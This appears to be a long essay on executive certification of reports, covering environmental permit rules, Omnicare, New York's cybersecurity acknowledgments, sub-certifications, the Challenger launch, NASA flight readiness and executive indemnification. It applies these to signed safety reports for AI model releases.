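Under the Clean Air Act, factories and power stations that are major sources of pollution need an operating permit. eCFR's *Permit applications*, the current text of the federal rule, requires a "responsible official" to certify that the application is true, accurate and complete, based on a belief "formed after reasonable inquiry". The official can be a senior officer or, in some cases, the plant manager. Because the statement also certifies that an inquiry was made, signing without one makes it false even if every figure in the application is correct.

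The EPA limited this inquiry in guidance from 1995. It told companies to review their existing permits and the federal and state requirements that apply to them, but they did not have to reconsider earlier decisions about which rules applied or run new emissions tests. They could generally estimate emissions from standard published figures, although the EPA preferred more accurate data when it was readily available. According to ALL4's *U.S. EPA Issues Back-to-Back Title V Guidance Memos*, the EPA returned to some of these ideas in spring 2026, in two memos meant to speed up permit renewals when nothing at the plant has changed.

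A reasonable inquiry under these rules therefore mostly means searching the information the company already has. This is fairly safe when regulators have good figures for how much a given type of boiler emits, but it would be much less safe for a product whose dangers nobody has measured, because even a thorough search would not reveal them.

If an applicant learns after the official signs that it left out a relevant fact or submitted a wrong one, it must promptly correct the application. An official who missed something after a reasonable inquiry has not lied, but the company must still correct the mistake once it finds it.

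Two other environmental certificates show how much the wording about inquiry can vary. eCFR's *Certification* covers plants that must plan for chemical accidents. Most signers vouch for the plan to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". The inquiry requirement prevents them from pleading ignorance of facts they could easily have found out.

The certificate for water pollution permits, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), is more specific about whom to ask. Signers state that staff prepared the document under a system designed to make qualified people gather and evaluate the information. They also state that they have questioned either the people who manage this system or those who gathered the information. This task is clear but perhaps too easy. A signer who asks one question and accepts a reassuring answer, as Carlos Abarca did at TSB,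 has made an inquiry, though it may not be reasonable.

### When a sincere opinion misleads

Executives can avoid stating facts by writing "we believe". Omnicare, then the largest US provider of pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in 2005 that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought its shares also sued, but did not accuse it of lying. They relied on section 11 of the Securities Act, which does not require investors to prove that a company meant to deceive them.

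The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) explains the difference between fact and opinion with an imaginary chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor brought out a better one last month, her statement is false, even if she hasn't heard about it. If she says only that she believes this, her statement is true as long as she does believe it. Omnicare had said it believed its contracts were legal, so the pension funds could not win just by showing that it had broken the law.

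But an opinion also gives people an impression of how it was formed. Investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful will probably assume that it consulted a lawyer. If it did not, or if its lawyers advised that the conduct was illegal, the omission can make the statement misleading. The chief executive's statement can mislead in the same way if she never looked at her competitors' specifications, even if she sincerely believed what she said.

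A company does not have to disclose every doubt. In the court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it. Leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if that lawyer turned out to be right. Readers also expect more checking behind a precise statement. If the chief executive says she believes the warehouse holds 1.3 million televisions, people will assume that somebody counted them.

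Companies can protect themselves by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. For example, a company that says it did not take legal advice has not misled anyone on that point. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled its investors, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

The ruling has since helped officers who sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. In August 2023 the federal appeals court in New York held that the section 302 certificates signed by officers of the insurer AmTrust were opinions. According to BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), the investors' claim failed because they had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved their certificates or had made no meaningful inquiry. The court kept this holding when it amended its decision in October 2024 but, according to Carlton Fields, revived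 a fraud claim against AmTrust's auditor, BDO, over its audit certification. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that a year later the Supreme Court declined BDO's request to review the case.

The Omnicare rule is hard for investors to use because they must describe what an officer failed to check before the court will let their claim go forward, and most of the evidence is inside the company. A regulator that can demand documents can use the rule much more easily.

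### New York's certify-or-acknowledge rule

Knowledge qualifiers help signers who are unaware of a problem, but not those who know that their company falls short of the rules. New York found that these signers also need a statement they can truthfully sign.

In 2017 New York's Department of Financial Services introduced cybersecurity rules for banks, insurers and other financial companies. The original version required senior management to certify compliance every year. According to JD Supra, the department's guidance allowed a company to certify only if it complied with every requirement that applied to it. BakerHostetler adds that any violation during the year ruled out certification, however minor and however quickly fixed.

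This left honest companies in a difficult position. Suppose an insurer found in June that one old server lacked a required safeguard, and repaired it the same afternoon. It could not truthfully certify compliance for that year, but the rule provided no other form to file. Many executives must have been tempted to certify anyway and hope that nobody checked. Some companies certified compliance despite more serious problems. In 2021 the regulator fined the financial firm National Securities $3 million, partly for certifying compliance before it had finished introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

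Since April 2024, companies have had a choice between certifying that they "materially complied" during the previous year and filing an acknowledgment of noncompliance. In an acknowledgment, the company lists each section of the rules with which it did not materially comply, describes how far it fell short, and either gives a timetable for fixing the problem or confirms that it has done so. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the certificate now needs the signatures of the chief executive and the chief information security officer, who runs the company's defences against hackers. The rule, as reproduced on the compliance website myctrl.tools, requires the same two signatures on an acknowledgment, so a chief executive cannot avoid signing by admitting noncompliance.

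The option to acknowledge violations makes it easier to be honest, but it carries some risk because it gives the regulator a signed list of them. Signing a false certificate is worse. Cooley advises that a false certificate is actionable in addition to the underlying violations, and that the signer could be personally liable. Because the acknowledgment is available, the signer also can no longer argue that there was no truthful form to file.

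The word "materially" also gives signers some leeway. The insurer with one faulty server can probably now certify compliance and save the acknowledgment for something serious. But the rule does not define material compliance, so companies have some room to call a serious weakness minor. They must keep the supporting documents for five years, so an inspector can question that judgement later. The second signature adds little in very small companies, where one person may hold both jobs. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, advice for insurance agents, tells anyone in that position to sign in both spaces.

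Federal rules offered such a choice before New York did. Clean Air Act applicants can disclose that a plant breaks the rules if they include a schedule of steps to fix it. In the summer of 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates took effect, the SEC ordered the heads of the largest US companies to swear to the accuracy of their past reports or explain why they could not. *SEC staff completes processing of CEO, CFO statements* reports that only 16 of the 947 companies due to respond by 14 August filed explanations or other kinds of statement. Those companies gave investors a warning that a compulsory certificate would have hidden or delayed.

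### A test result that stops two levels down

Suppose an AI company has to publish a report on the tests of its new model, and the chief executive must certify that the report is accurate and complete. In one test, the model helps an amateur break into a simulated water-treatment plant. The team leader who ran the test suspects a fault in the simulation and decides to repeat the test before telling the head of safety, who reports to the chief executive. The company publishes the report without the result, and the chief executive signs the certification.

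If her certificate has no qualifier, it is false, but whether she is liable depends on the penalty clause. Under a clause like section 906, she has committed no crime because she did not know the report was wrong. A law that ignored her state of mind would hold her liable for a decision she never heard about.

If a chief executive certifies a safety report "based on my knowledge" without knowing about a bad test result, the certificate is true. It would not be true if she had told the head of safety that she expected bad results and did not want to see them before signing, since that would probably count as wilful blindness. The company may be in a weaker position than she is. *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012) describes a "collective knowledge" theory under which prosecutors add together what different employees know. On that theory, the company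 could be treated as knowing about the test even though its chief executive does not.

If the certificate refers to a reasonable inquiry, investigators would ask what she did before signing. Asking the head of safety whether everything was fine would probably not be enough for a release with serious risks. She would have a much better defence if she had required every test team to list its worst results, including any it doubted, and the team leader had left this result out. Under the water-permit wording, she could question only the head of safety, who manages the system, and would still not hear about the test.

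The words "in all material respects" would not help her much. A real attack on a water supply would be so serious that a result like this could matter a great deal, even if there is a good chance that the simulation was faulty. The omission might turn out to be immaterial if the second test showed that the model had succeeded only because of a bug.

She might instead have written that she believed the report was complete. Under the reasoning in Omnicare, that could mislead readers if they assumed someone had collected every team's results and nobody had. But if she had known about the test, and six experienced colleagues had examined and dismissed it, she could probably state her belief without mentioning one tester's doubts.

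A rule like New York's would not directly protect her, because she would choose to certify without knowing that there was anything to acknowledge. But it could make this situation less likely. The head of safety, who is one level closer to the test, would have to sign too. New York also requires the security chief to report material problems to senior management in good time (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4*). And the team leader would have less reason to keep quiet if the company could report a bad result and still meet its filing deadline.

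### Whether qualifiers reward ignorance

The objection to knowledge qualifiers is that knowing less lets a signer certify more. The chief executive in the example is safest under "based on my knowledge" if her staff have learned, without her telling them, that she dislikes bad news. She would not count as wilfully blind in law, because she never suspected a particular problem or took steps to avoid hearing about it. Congress passed section 302 after executives had claimed ignorance, yet "based on my knowledge" still lets signers use much of that excuse.

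The case for qualifiers is that nobody who runs a large company can know that every sentence in a long report is true. If the law required an unqualified statement, the most scrupulous executives might refuse to sign, and companies would look for people who worried less. Or everyone would sign, and lawyers would learn to read the words loosely, as manufacturers of medicines have done with "full compliance". The public would then have a stronger promise on paper, but executives would know no more than before.

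This is a good reason to have some qualifier, but not one that requires so little of the signer. A reasonable-inquiry requirement protects an executive who looked carefully and missed something, but not one who never looked. It also makes sense to leave out the qualifier when signers describe their own actions, because a chief executive may not know whether all the tests were sound, but she knows whether she read the results. Section 302 already works partly this way.

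The main weakness of a reasonable-inquiry standard is that someone has to enforce it against people who were careless but not dishonest. The SEC has shown little interest in doing so. CLS Blue Sky Blog counts fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024, while the agency brought 784 enforcement actions in total in the 2023 fiscal year alone. Jones Day (2026) reports that the SEC has since focused even more on intentional misconduct. An executive aware of these trends might reasonably conclude that a careless inquiry carries little personal risk, even if the certificate requires a careful one.

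## Sub-certifications beneath the signing executive

The chief executive of a large company can make a reasonable inquiry only by asking other people, and most public companies collect the answers in sub-certifications. Division heads, lawyers and accountants each sign for their own part of the business, and the chief executive and chief financial officer rely on these statements much as a Qualified Person relies on confirmations from other factories.

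Sarbanes-Oxley does not require sub-certifications, as FindLaw points out, but companies adopted them quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reports that over two-thirds of 555 finance officials surveyed already had to certify information they supplied. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92 percent of 102 companies surveyed in late 2025 used sub-certifications. The respondents all belonged to the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, so the share among all public companies may be lower.

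### One quarter, from the forms to the signature

In the earlier example, a software company's head of sales has secretly given a customer a letter allowing it to cancel a $40 million order. The quarter ends on 31 March, and the certified report is due about 40 days later.

The controller, who runs the accounts department, first decides who has to sign. Half the companies in EY's survey have between 11 and 30 signers, and a quarter have more than 50. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Benchmarking SOX 302 Sub-Certifications* (2018) found that 19 percent had more than 50, though the two surveys may have covered different companies. Most signers are senior. About 71 percent of companies in the newer survey ask other top executives to sign, but only 9 percent ask managers. Finance departments sign at 96 percent of companies and sales departments at 18 percent. Suppose this company asks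 sales to sign, along with a contracts manager who has found a copy of the letter.

In early April the controller sends out a questionnaire. Most companies do this after the quarter ends and give people two weeks or less to reply. Signers usually confirm that they have followed the internal controls and regulations that apply to their area. About half of companies also ask about undisclosed problems with customers or suppliers, the question most likely to bring the letter to light. The head of sales reports no problems. The contracts manager writes an exception, meaning a departure from the standard statement, and attaches the letter.

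The controller now has to find out whether the exception matters, probably with help from the company's lawyers. About a third of companies have no formal process for this. When a form is missing, 74 percent chase the signer informally, while 14 percent automatically escalate to the next level of management.

If the letter is genuine, the exception should go to the disclosure committee, a group of senior staff that the SEC advised companies in 2002 to set up. The committee would recommend taking the $40 million out of revenue. But 44 percent of companies manage sub-certifications separately from the committee, and at one of those companies, the members might hear of the letter only if the controller mentions it.

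BCLP advises the chief executive and finance chief to meet the audit committee before they sign, to review the procedures behind the certificate and any issues that came up. In early May the two officers sign a corrected report. If the head of sales committed fraud, they also have to tell the auditors and the audit committee about it.

Such discoveries seem unusual. Many companies in EY's survey said they had never, or only rarely, found a concern through sub-certifications. Perhaps their staff resolve problems before the forms arrive, or don't report them on the forms. One respondent said that the process rarely produces a formal concern but can prompt conversations and changes to draft reports, which may be more useful than the signatures.

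### What a sub-certification does legally

A full set of clean sub-certifications is evidence of what the signing executive knew and how she tried to find out. It is much weaker evidence if she had reason to doubt them. FindLaw warns that signatures from junior managers do not replace the officers' own diligence.

How much a warning sign matters depends on who is suing. Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that an officer meant to deceive them or was reckless. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline* (2006), a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, held in *Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation* (2006) that a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate does not in itself indicate intent or recklessness. The court said a certificate could count against an officer who had reason to suspect a misstatement because of glaring irregularities or other "red flags".

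Investors have found this hard to show. Shearman & Sterling's *New Jersey District Court Dismisses Putative Securities Fraud Class Action* describes a 2019 suit that failed because the investors alleged neither weaknesses so obvious that the officers must have known of them nor red flags that the officers ignored. In a case against Costco's officers, reproduced by FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that red flags plus access to the underlying facts were enough. An executive with clean sub-certifications and one ambiguous warning will therefore often defeat investors' fraud claims.

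The SEC can bring some cases for negligence alone, and has done so against people below the chief executive. The SEC (2021) accused the food company Kraft Heinz of improperly recording $208 million of cost savings in nearly 300 transactions. Klaus Hofmann, the chief procurement officer, had allegedly approved several improper supplier contracts despite numerous warning signs, and had certified that his division's financial statements were accurate and complete. He agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

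The chief operating officer, Eduardo Pelleissone, paid a $300,000 penalty. The SEC found that he had seen many warning signs but still pressed the procurement division for unrealistic savings, then approved the company's accounts as a member of the disclosure committee. Neither man admitted wrongdoing, and because both settled, no court ruled on the SEC's findings. The SEC did not announce charges against the chief executive or finance chief.

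A sub-certification is an internal document, so sections 302 and 906 do not apply to it directly. Someone who signs a false one can still lose their job, and the SEC can use the document as evidence of other violations, such as misleading the company's accountants. Clean reports from subordinates are a poor defence for anyone who has seen the warning signs and must answer to a regulator. The British regulator took a similar view of the supplier assurances that TSB's Carlos Abarca relied on.

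### How much bad news reaches the top

Even conscientious managers sometimes fail to pass on bad news, because they misunderstand it, think it is minor or expect to fix it first. Suppose a problem has to pass through five layers of management, and each layer passes it on nine times in ten. The chance that it reaches the chief executive is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, so she would not hear of roughly four problems in ten.

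A second chain of five layers, independent of the first, helps a lot. Each chain fails with probability 0.41, so both fail with probability 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17, and the news arrives with probability 0.83. Other arrangements give different results:

| Arrangement | Chance that the news arrives |
|---|---|
| Five layers | 0.59 |
| Five layers, one of which passes on bad news only half the time | 0.33 |
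| Three layers | 0.73 |
| Two independent chains of five layers | 0.83 |
| Two chains of five layers that start with the same person | 0.79 |
| Five layers, plus an independent direct route that works nine times in ten | 0.96 |

Judging by these illustrative numbers, a short direct route is more useful than a second long one. The calculation assumes that layers fail independently, which real ones often don't. If everybody knows that the chief executive wants to launch in June, every layer in both chains becomes less likely to pass on a reason to wait.

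### How the forms fail

Signing should make each layer more reliable, but this depends on the form. At 68 percent of the companies in EY's survey, every signer gets the same questionnaire. A questionnaire that has to suit both the head of tax and the head of human resources will mostly contain general statements, which people can learn to sign without much thought. Only 3 percent of the companies require signers to take regular training.

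Exceptions can also disappear on the way up to the signing executive. Suppose the controller gets the contracts manager's exception the day before the disclosure committee meets. He phones to ask whether she is sure the letter is binding, and whether she would mind taking the exception out while the lawyers look into it. She sends a clean form. The complete set of clean forms then reassures the committee more than having no forms would, but gives it a less accurate picture.

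With forty signers, it can become unclear who is responsible for the whole, a danger FindLaw describes as "no one knows where [the buck] stops". The sales department may know about a cancellation letter but not the rule on when to count revenue, while the accountants who know the rule are unaware of the letter. Each can truthfully sign for their own part, and the chief executive relies on those signatures when signing for the whole.

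Junior signers have an additional problem, because the person who asks for their signature often decides their pay. An employee who knows that her boss has signed a false form can report him only by contradicting a document with his name on it. His signature may also make her less likely to speak up because she feels that the matter is now his responsibility.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

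NASA already had a series of signed certificates. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and reviews at three higher levels followed, ending with NASA's associate administrator for space flight. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed the company's certificate for the boosters on 9 January. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found no mention of the O-ring problem in that certificate or in the several inches of paper from the readiness reviews. Yet NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After damage on an earlier flight, it had placed a formal constraint on launches, but Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint six times in a row. Officials at the two most senior levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

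On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at liftoff. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. On a conference call with NASA, the company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy challenged the reasoning, and a senior Marshall engineer, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

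Thiokol's staff then went off the line for half an hour. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. Lund later testified that they had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, when normally they had to prove that it was ready. They couldn't prove it would fail, so Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol recommended launching, and Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

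Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, recorded in *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that he told Mulloy he would not sign the letter and that it would have to come from the factory in Utah (McDonald, 1986). Kilminster signed and faxed it. McDonald kept arguing for a delay, and the NASA managers told him that his concerns were not his problem but that they would pass them on in an advisory capacity.

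Accounts differ on how unusual it was for Kilminster to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reported that McDonald normally signed the consent form. Mulloy testified that Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents, and said he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign. Either way, McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch, because Thiokol could have someone else sign. McDonald later told NPR's Howard Berkes that refusing was "the smartest decision I ever made in my lifetime", according to Berkes's obituary of him (KPBS, 2021).

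The signed fax then helped keep the objections from going further. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked why he had not told the officials in charge of the launch, he replied that he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not be significant. The launch director and the officials at the top two levels testified that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

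Senior officials might have heard about the O-rings by other routes, but these depended on Marshall. Projects had to report anomalies from each flight to the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich. He testified that the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in those reports.

### NASA's flight readiness certificate today

NASA still uses signed certificates. In March 2026, two senior officials, Amit Kshatriya and Lori Glaze, signed the one for Artemis II, a flight to take four astronauts around the Moon (NASA, 2026). Under the rules for astronaut flights on privately built spacecraft, the certificates can record doubts as well as approvals.

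Under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022), each office signs specific statements about its own work, and a database links those statements to the evidence. An office that cannot fully meet a statement normally has to file an exception identifying the statement, the risk to the flight and the date by which the office expects to finish the work. Before the flight, either the work must be finished or a senior official must accept the risk.

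Under the plan, staff at any level who disagree with a decision can either support it anyway or formally dissent. If they dissent, the chair of the review must take the decision to more senior management, where the chair and a representative of the dissenter's organisation jointly present the facts they agree on and their respective positions. If the chair of the higher review accepts the risk, the dissent stays on record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Under such a rule, McDonald's objection would have gone up to the launch officials along with his reasons.

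Officials can also object after the signing. For launches under a separate NASA policy, they hold a final poll about five minutes before liftoff, and everyone polled has to answer "Go".

These procedures cannot make people dissent, and even a well-documented decision can be wrong. In 2024 NASA cleared Boeing's Starliner capsule for its first flight with astronauts. Several thrusters failed on the way to the space station, and NASA returned the capsule to Earth without them.

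### Designing a better cascade

Companies could copy NASA's exceptions fairly easily. The form could ask each signer to describe the most serious unresolved problem in their area, which takes more thought than confirming that there are none. Anyone who closes an exception should have to sign for the closure and give a reason, and the exception's original wording should stay attached all the way up to the chief executive. If one person refuses to sign and another signs instead, the chief executive should see both names.

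Written exceptions can become evidence against the company. BCLP suggests that companies consider whether and how to record the way they resolved warning signs, since opponents in a lawsuit can demand the emails. A company that keeps no record avoids that risk, but its executives have less to show that they checked. A chief executive who receives 300 exceptions may also miss the one that matters, so someone has to rank them, preferably without deleting any.

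A direct route to the board protects against managers who hide problems. In June 2002 WorldCom's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, took her findings on the company's disguised costs to the board's audit committee, although the finance chief had asked her to postpone the audit. Sarbanes-Oxley now requires audit committees to have a procedure for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting. Sub-certification results could also go to the audit committee, but 38 percent of the companies in EY's survey do not report them at its regular quarterly meeting.

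For the release of an AI model, the cascade could start with the teams that trained the model, tested it for dangerous abilities, built its safeguards and secured its weights. Each team leader would sign for specific facts, such as which tests the team ran, the worst results, and what it did not have time to test. Someone would also have to sign that the tested version is the one the company will release, because the training team might change the model after the testers sign. In the earlier example of the simulated water-treatment plant, the team leader would list the bad result as an exception and explain why the simulation might be faulty. The chief executive could decide whether to wait for the second test, and if she did not wait, the team leader could send a dissent to the board.

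## Indemnities, insurance and clawbacks

A chief executive who certifies that a new model is safe to launch has little to fear from a $10 million penalty if her company or its insurer will pay it. Indemnification, a company's payment of an executive's legal costs, settlements or penalties, can shift these costs from the executive to shareholders. Clawbacks make the executive bear a cost herself by recovering pay she has already received.

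### How much of the threat reaches the signer

A simple formula shows how these arrangements combine. For an executive who has signed a false certificate, the expected personal cost is:

d × a × [(1 − i)F + B + J]

Let d be the chance that someone discovers the falsehood, and a the chance that investigators then attribute it to the signer. F is the penalty, and i is the share of F that others pay. B is the pay the signer must return. J is the amount she would pay to avoid losses that nobody else can bear for her, such as a ban or a prison sentence.

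The figures below are illustrative and based on a 30 percent chance of discovery, a 20 percent chance of attribution and a $10 million penalty.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected personal cost |
|---|---|---|
| The signer has no cover and no clawback applies | 0.3 × 0.2 × $10m | $0.6m |
| Others pay 90 percent of the penalty | 0.3 × 0.2 × $1m | $0.06m |
| Others pay 90 percent, but the signer loses $20m of pay | 0.3 × 0.2 × $21m | $1.26m |
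| She also faces a ban that she would pay $15m to avoid | 0.3 × 0.2 × $36m | $2.16m |
| As above, but the chance of attribution is 60 percent | 0.3 × 0.6 × $36m | $6.48m |

With 90 percent cover, a $10 million penalty costs the signer the same as an uninsured $1 million penalty. The last row shows that certification might make it harder to blame the whole company and nobody in particular, because a named executive signs the statement. It does not give the signer any more wealth for regulators to take.

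The formula gives the cost to an executive of signing a false certificate, which is much larger than her financial gain from checking further. Suppose another month of tests would cut the chance of a false certificate from 15 percent to 5 percent. In the third row, those tests would save the signer an expected $126,000, a tenth of $1.26 million. An executive who considers only her own money might well decide that a month's delay would cost her more.

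### What a Delaware company can pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation. Many other large US companies are also incorporated there. Section 145 of the Delaware Code, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), allows Delaware corporations to indemnify people who face a lawsuit, prosecution or investigation because of their work for the company.

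The power is broadest when the opponent is an outsider, such as a customer or a government. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*, a teaching text, explains that the company may then pay judgments, fines and settlements. The executive must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed her conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful. A settlement or conviction does not automatically show that she failed to meet these conditions.

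Suppose a state fines an AI executive $1 million because she certified a safety report without making a reasonable inquiry. Her company could probably pay the fine if she honestly thought the report was accurate, but probably not if she knew it was false. The default rule therefore protects careless signers, who are the hardest to hold liable under fraud law. Legislators who want careless signers to pay their own fines would have to prohibit indemnification explicitly.

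A company has less power to indemnify an executive in a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue her on the company's behalf. Any money she pays goes to the company, so reimbursing her would be pointless. Open Casebook notes that the company cannot indemnify her for judgments. It can pay her legal expenses, but it needs a court's approval if the court has found her liable.

A Delaware corporation must cover the legal expenses of an officer who wins "on the merits or otherwise", wording that the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 203* (2022) kept when it amended the statute. "Otherwise" can include a case that a judge dismisses on a technicality.

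The company can also pay for an officer's lawyers while the case is still going on. According to a securities filing by the timeshare company HGV, the officer must first promise to repay the money if she turns out not to be entitled to indemnification. Getting it back may be difficult, because a trial can take years and by the end the officer may have lost her job and much of her wealth.

Many companies sign contracts with their executives that turn the power to indemnify into a duty. These contracts usually require the company to pay whatever Delaware law allows, so a new board cannot refuse to pay for an unpopular former chief executive. Anthropic filed 14 material contracts with its S-1, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists indemnification, severance and directors' pay among their subjects.

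### What insurance adds

Indemnification is worth little if the company is bankrupt. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can pay instead, and it can also cover some losses that the company is not allowed to pay. PropertyCasualty360's *Sample Delaware Indemnification Provision* (2008) lets a company buy insurance for its officers "whether or not the Corporation would have the power to indemnify" them. An insurer can therefore pay to settle a derivative suit on an officer's behalf.

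A typical directors' and officers' policy pays executives directly when the company cannot, reimburses the company when it has indemnified them, and covers some claims against the company itself. These payments often come out of a single limit. If investors sue both the company and its chief executive, the company's share of the settlement can use up money that she was counting on. Some companies buy a separate policy, known as Side A, that pays only individuals.

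Directors and officers (D&O) policies exclude fraud, deliberate crime and illegal personal profit, but most of these exclusions apply only after a court has reached a final judgment that can no longer be appealed. Suppose investors sue a finance chief who knowingly certified false accounts. Her insurer pays her lawyers for three years, and she then settles for $8 million without admitting anything. Because no court has found fraud, the insurer may have to pay the settlement too. If she had gone to trial and lost every appeal, she could have had to pay the judgment herself. This gives even a guilty executive a good reason to settle, and most such cases end in settlement.

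Since 2022, Delaware law has allowed a company to insure its executives through a captive, an insurer that the company owns (Fox Rothschild, *DGCL Section 145*). A captive can pay for an officer's carelessness, but not for fraud, deliberate crime or a knowing violation of the law once a final judgment has established it. AI companies may find captives appealing if outside insurers become reluctant to cover them, but a captive's money ultimately comes from the company that owns it, so it helps most if that company has set enough aside before getting into trouble.

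### How rarely directors pay

The best evidence on who pays concerns outside directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work in its management. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years of US litigation in which outside directors of public companies paid damages or legal expenses themselves. In almost all other cases, the company, its insurer or a major shareholder paid. Only one of the 13 cases involved payment after a trial, the *Van Gorkom* case of 1985.

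Two of the exceptions came from the scandals that led to Sarbanes-Oxley. WorldCom's 12 outside directors paid $24.75 million of their own money to settle with investors. Ten of Enron's outside directors paid $13 million to investors and $1.5 million to settle with the US Department of Labor over employees' retirement savings. There was no evidence that any of these directors had knowingly taken part in the frauds. In both cases the investors' lead representative insisted on personal payments, and New York State's comptroller said he wanted to send a message to other boards.

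Black and his co-authors concluded that payments from directors' own money would stay rare because they require a "perfect storm", in which the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, investors have a strong or very large claim under securities law, and the people most to blame are rich enough to be worth pursuing. If the company is solvent, an investor who holds out for a director's own money usually has to accept less money overall, which harms the other investors in the suit.

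The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a cross-border analysis drawing on the same research, found that directors rarely pay personally in any of the countries it covers, although the law varies greatly between them.

An executive who signs certificates probably faces more personal risk than these directors did. She works at the company full time, so investors can more easily argue that she knew about a problem, and regulators pursue officers much more often than part-time directors. The study also predates the 2022 clawback rules. It is good evidence of how completely indemnification and insurance can cover the costs of ordinary lawsuits, but it does not estimate what share of a chief executive's losses they would cover.

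### Fines that others may not pay

Regulators can make the signer bear more of a penalty by forbidding others to pay it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority bars financial firms from paying fines it imposes on their current or former employees. Firms also may not buy or claim on insurance against its fines, though they can insure the cost of defending an investigation. The Prudential Regulation Authority has similar rules, so Carlos Abarca presumably had to pay his own £81,620 fine for his part in TSB's failed migration.

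British company law extends part of this ban beyond finance. A company may not indemnify its directors against criminal fines or regulatory penalties, and this rule would apply to a British AI developer.

In the United States, the SEC gets a similar result through its standard settlement terms, which require defendants to promise not to seek reimbursement for civil penalties from an insurer or anyone else. The $300,000 that Kraft Heinz's Eduardo Pelleissone agreed to pay was therefore probably his own money, although the company could still have paid his lawyers.

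In the formula, these rules set i to zero for the fine. This matters less when the fine is as small as Abarca's. An American chief executive may lose far more when a regulator tries to claw back her pay.

### Clawbacks after a restatement

Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which the SEC used in *SEC v. Jensen*, requires the chief executive and finance chief to repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first issued the faulty accounts, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. Only the SEC can enforce the section.

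William McGuire, the former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, settled with the SEC in 2007 over stock options that the company had secretly backdated to days when its shares were cheaper. He paid a civil penalty of $7 million and gave up about $448 million in bonuses, share profits and options. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, who had run the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million even though the SEC had never accused him of taking part in the accounting fraud there.

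Companies cannot reimburse officers for money clawed back under section 304. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a settlement under which the body-armour maker DHB Industries would have indemnified two former officers against section 304 claims. The court held that the deal would defeat the SEC's power to enforce the section.

SEC Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, requires stock exchanges to delist companies that don't recover excess incentive pay from executive officers after an accounting restatement. Suppose a chief executive receives a $5 million bonus because reported profits beat a target, but under the corrected accounts she would have earned only $3 million. The company must recover the other $2 million, even if nobody did anything wrong. The rule covers the three financial years before the company had to restate, and applies to both current and former officers.

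Rule 10D-1 also forbids a company to indemnify its officers for pay it recovers from them or to pay for their insurance against that loss. Officers may buy such insurance with their own money.

The formula understates the effect of Rule 10D-1, which applies even when nobody is at fault. Investigators don't have to attribute the error to the signer, so B should not be multiplied by a. With the figures from the third row of the table, the expected cost becomes 0.3 × (0.2 × $1m + $20m), or about $6.1 million instead of $1.26 million. The rule therefore gives executives a reason to care about errors that nobody could trace to them.

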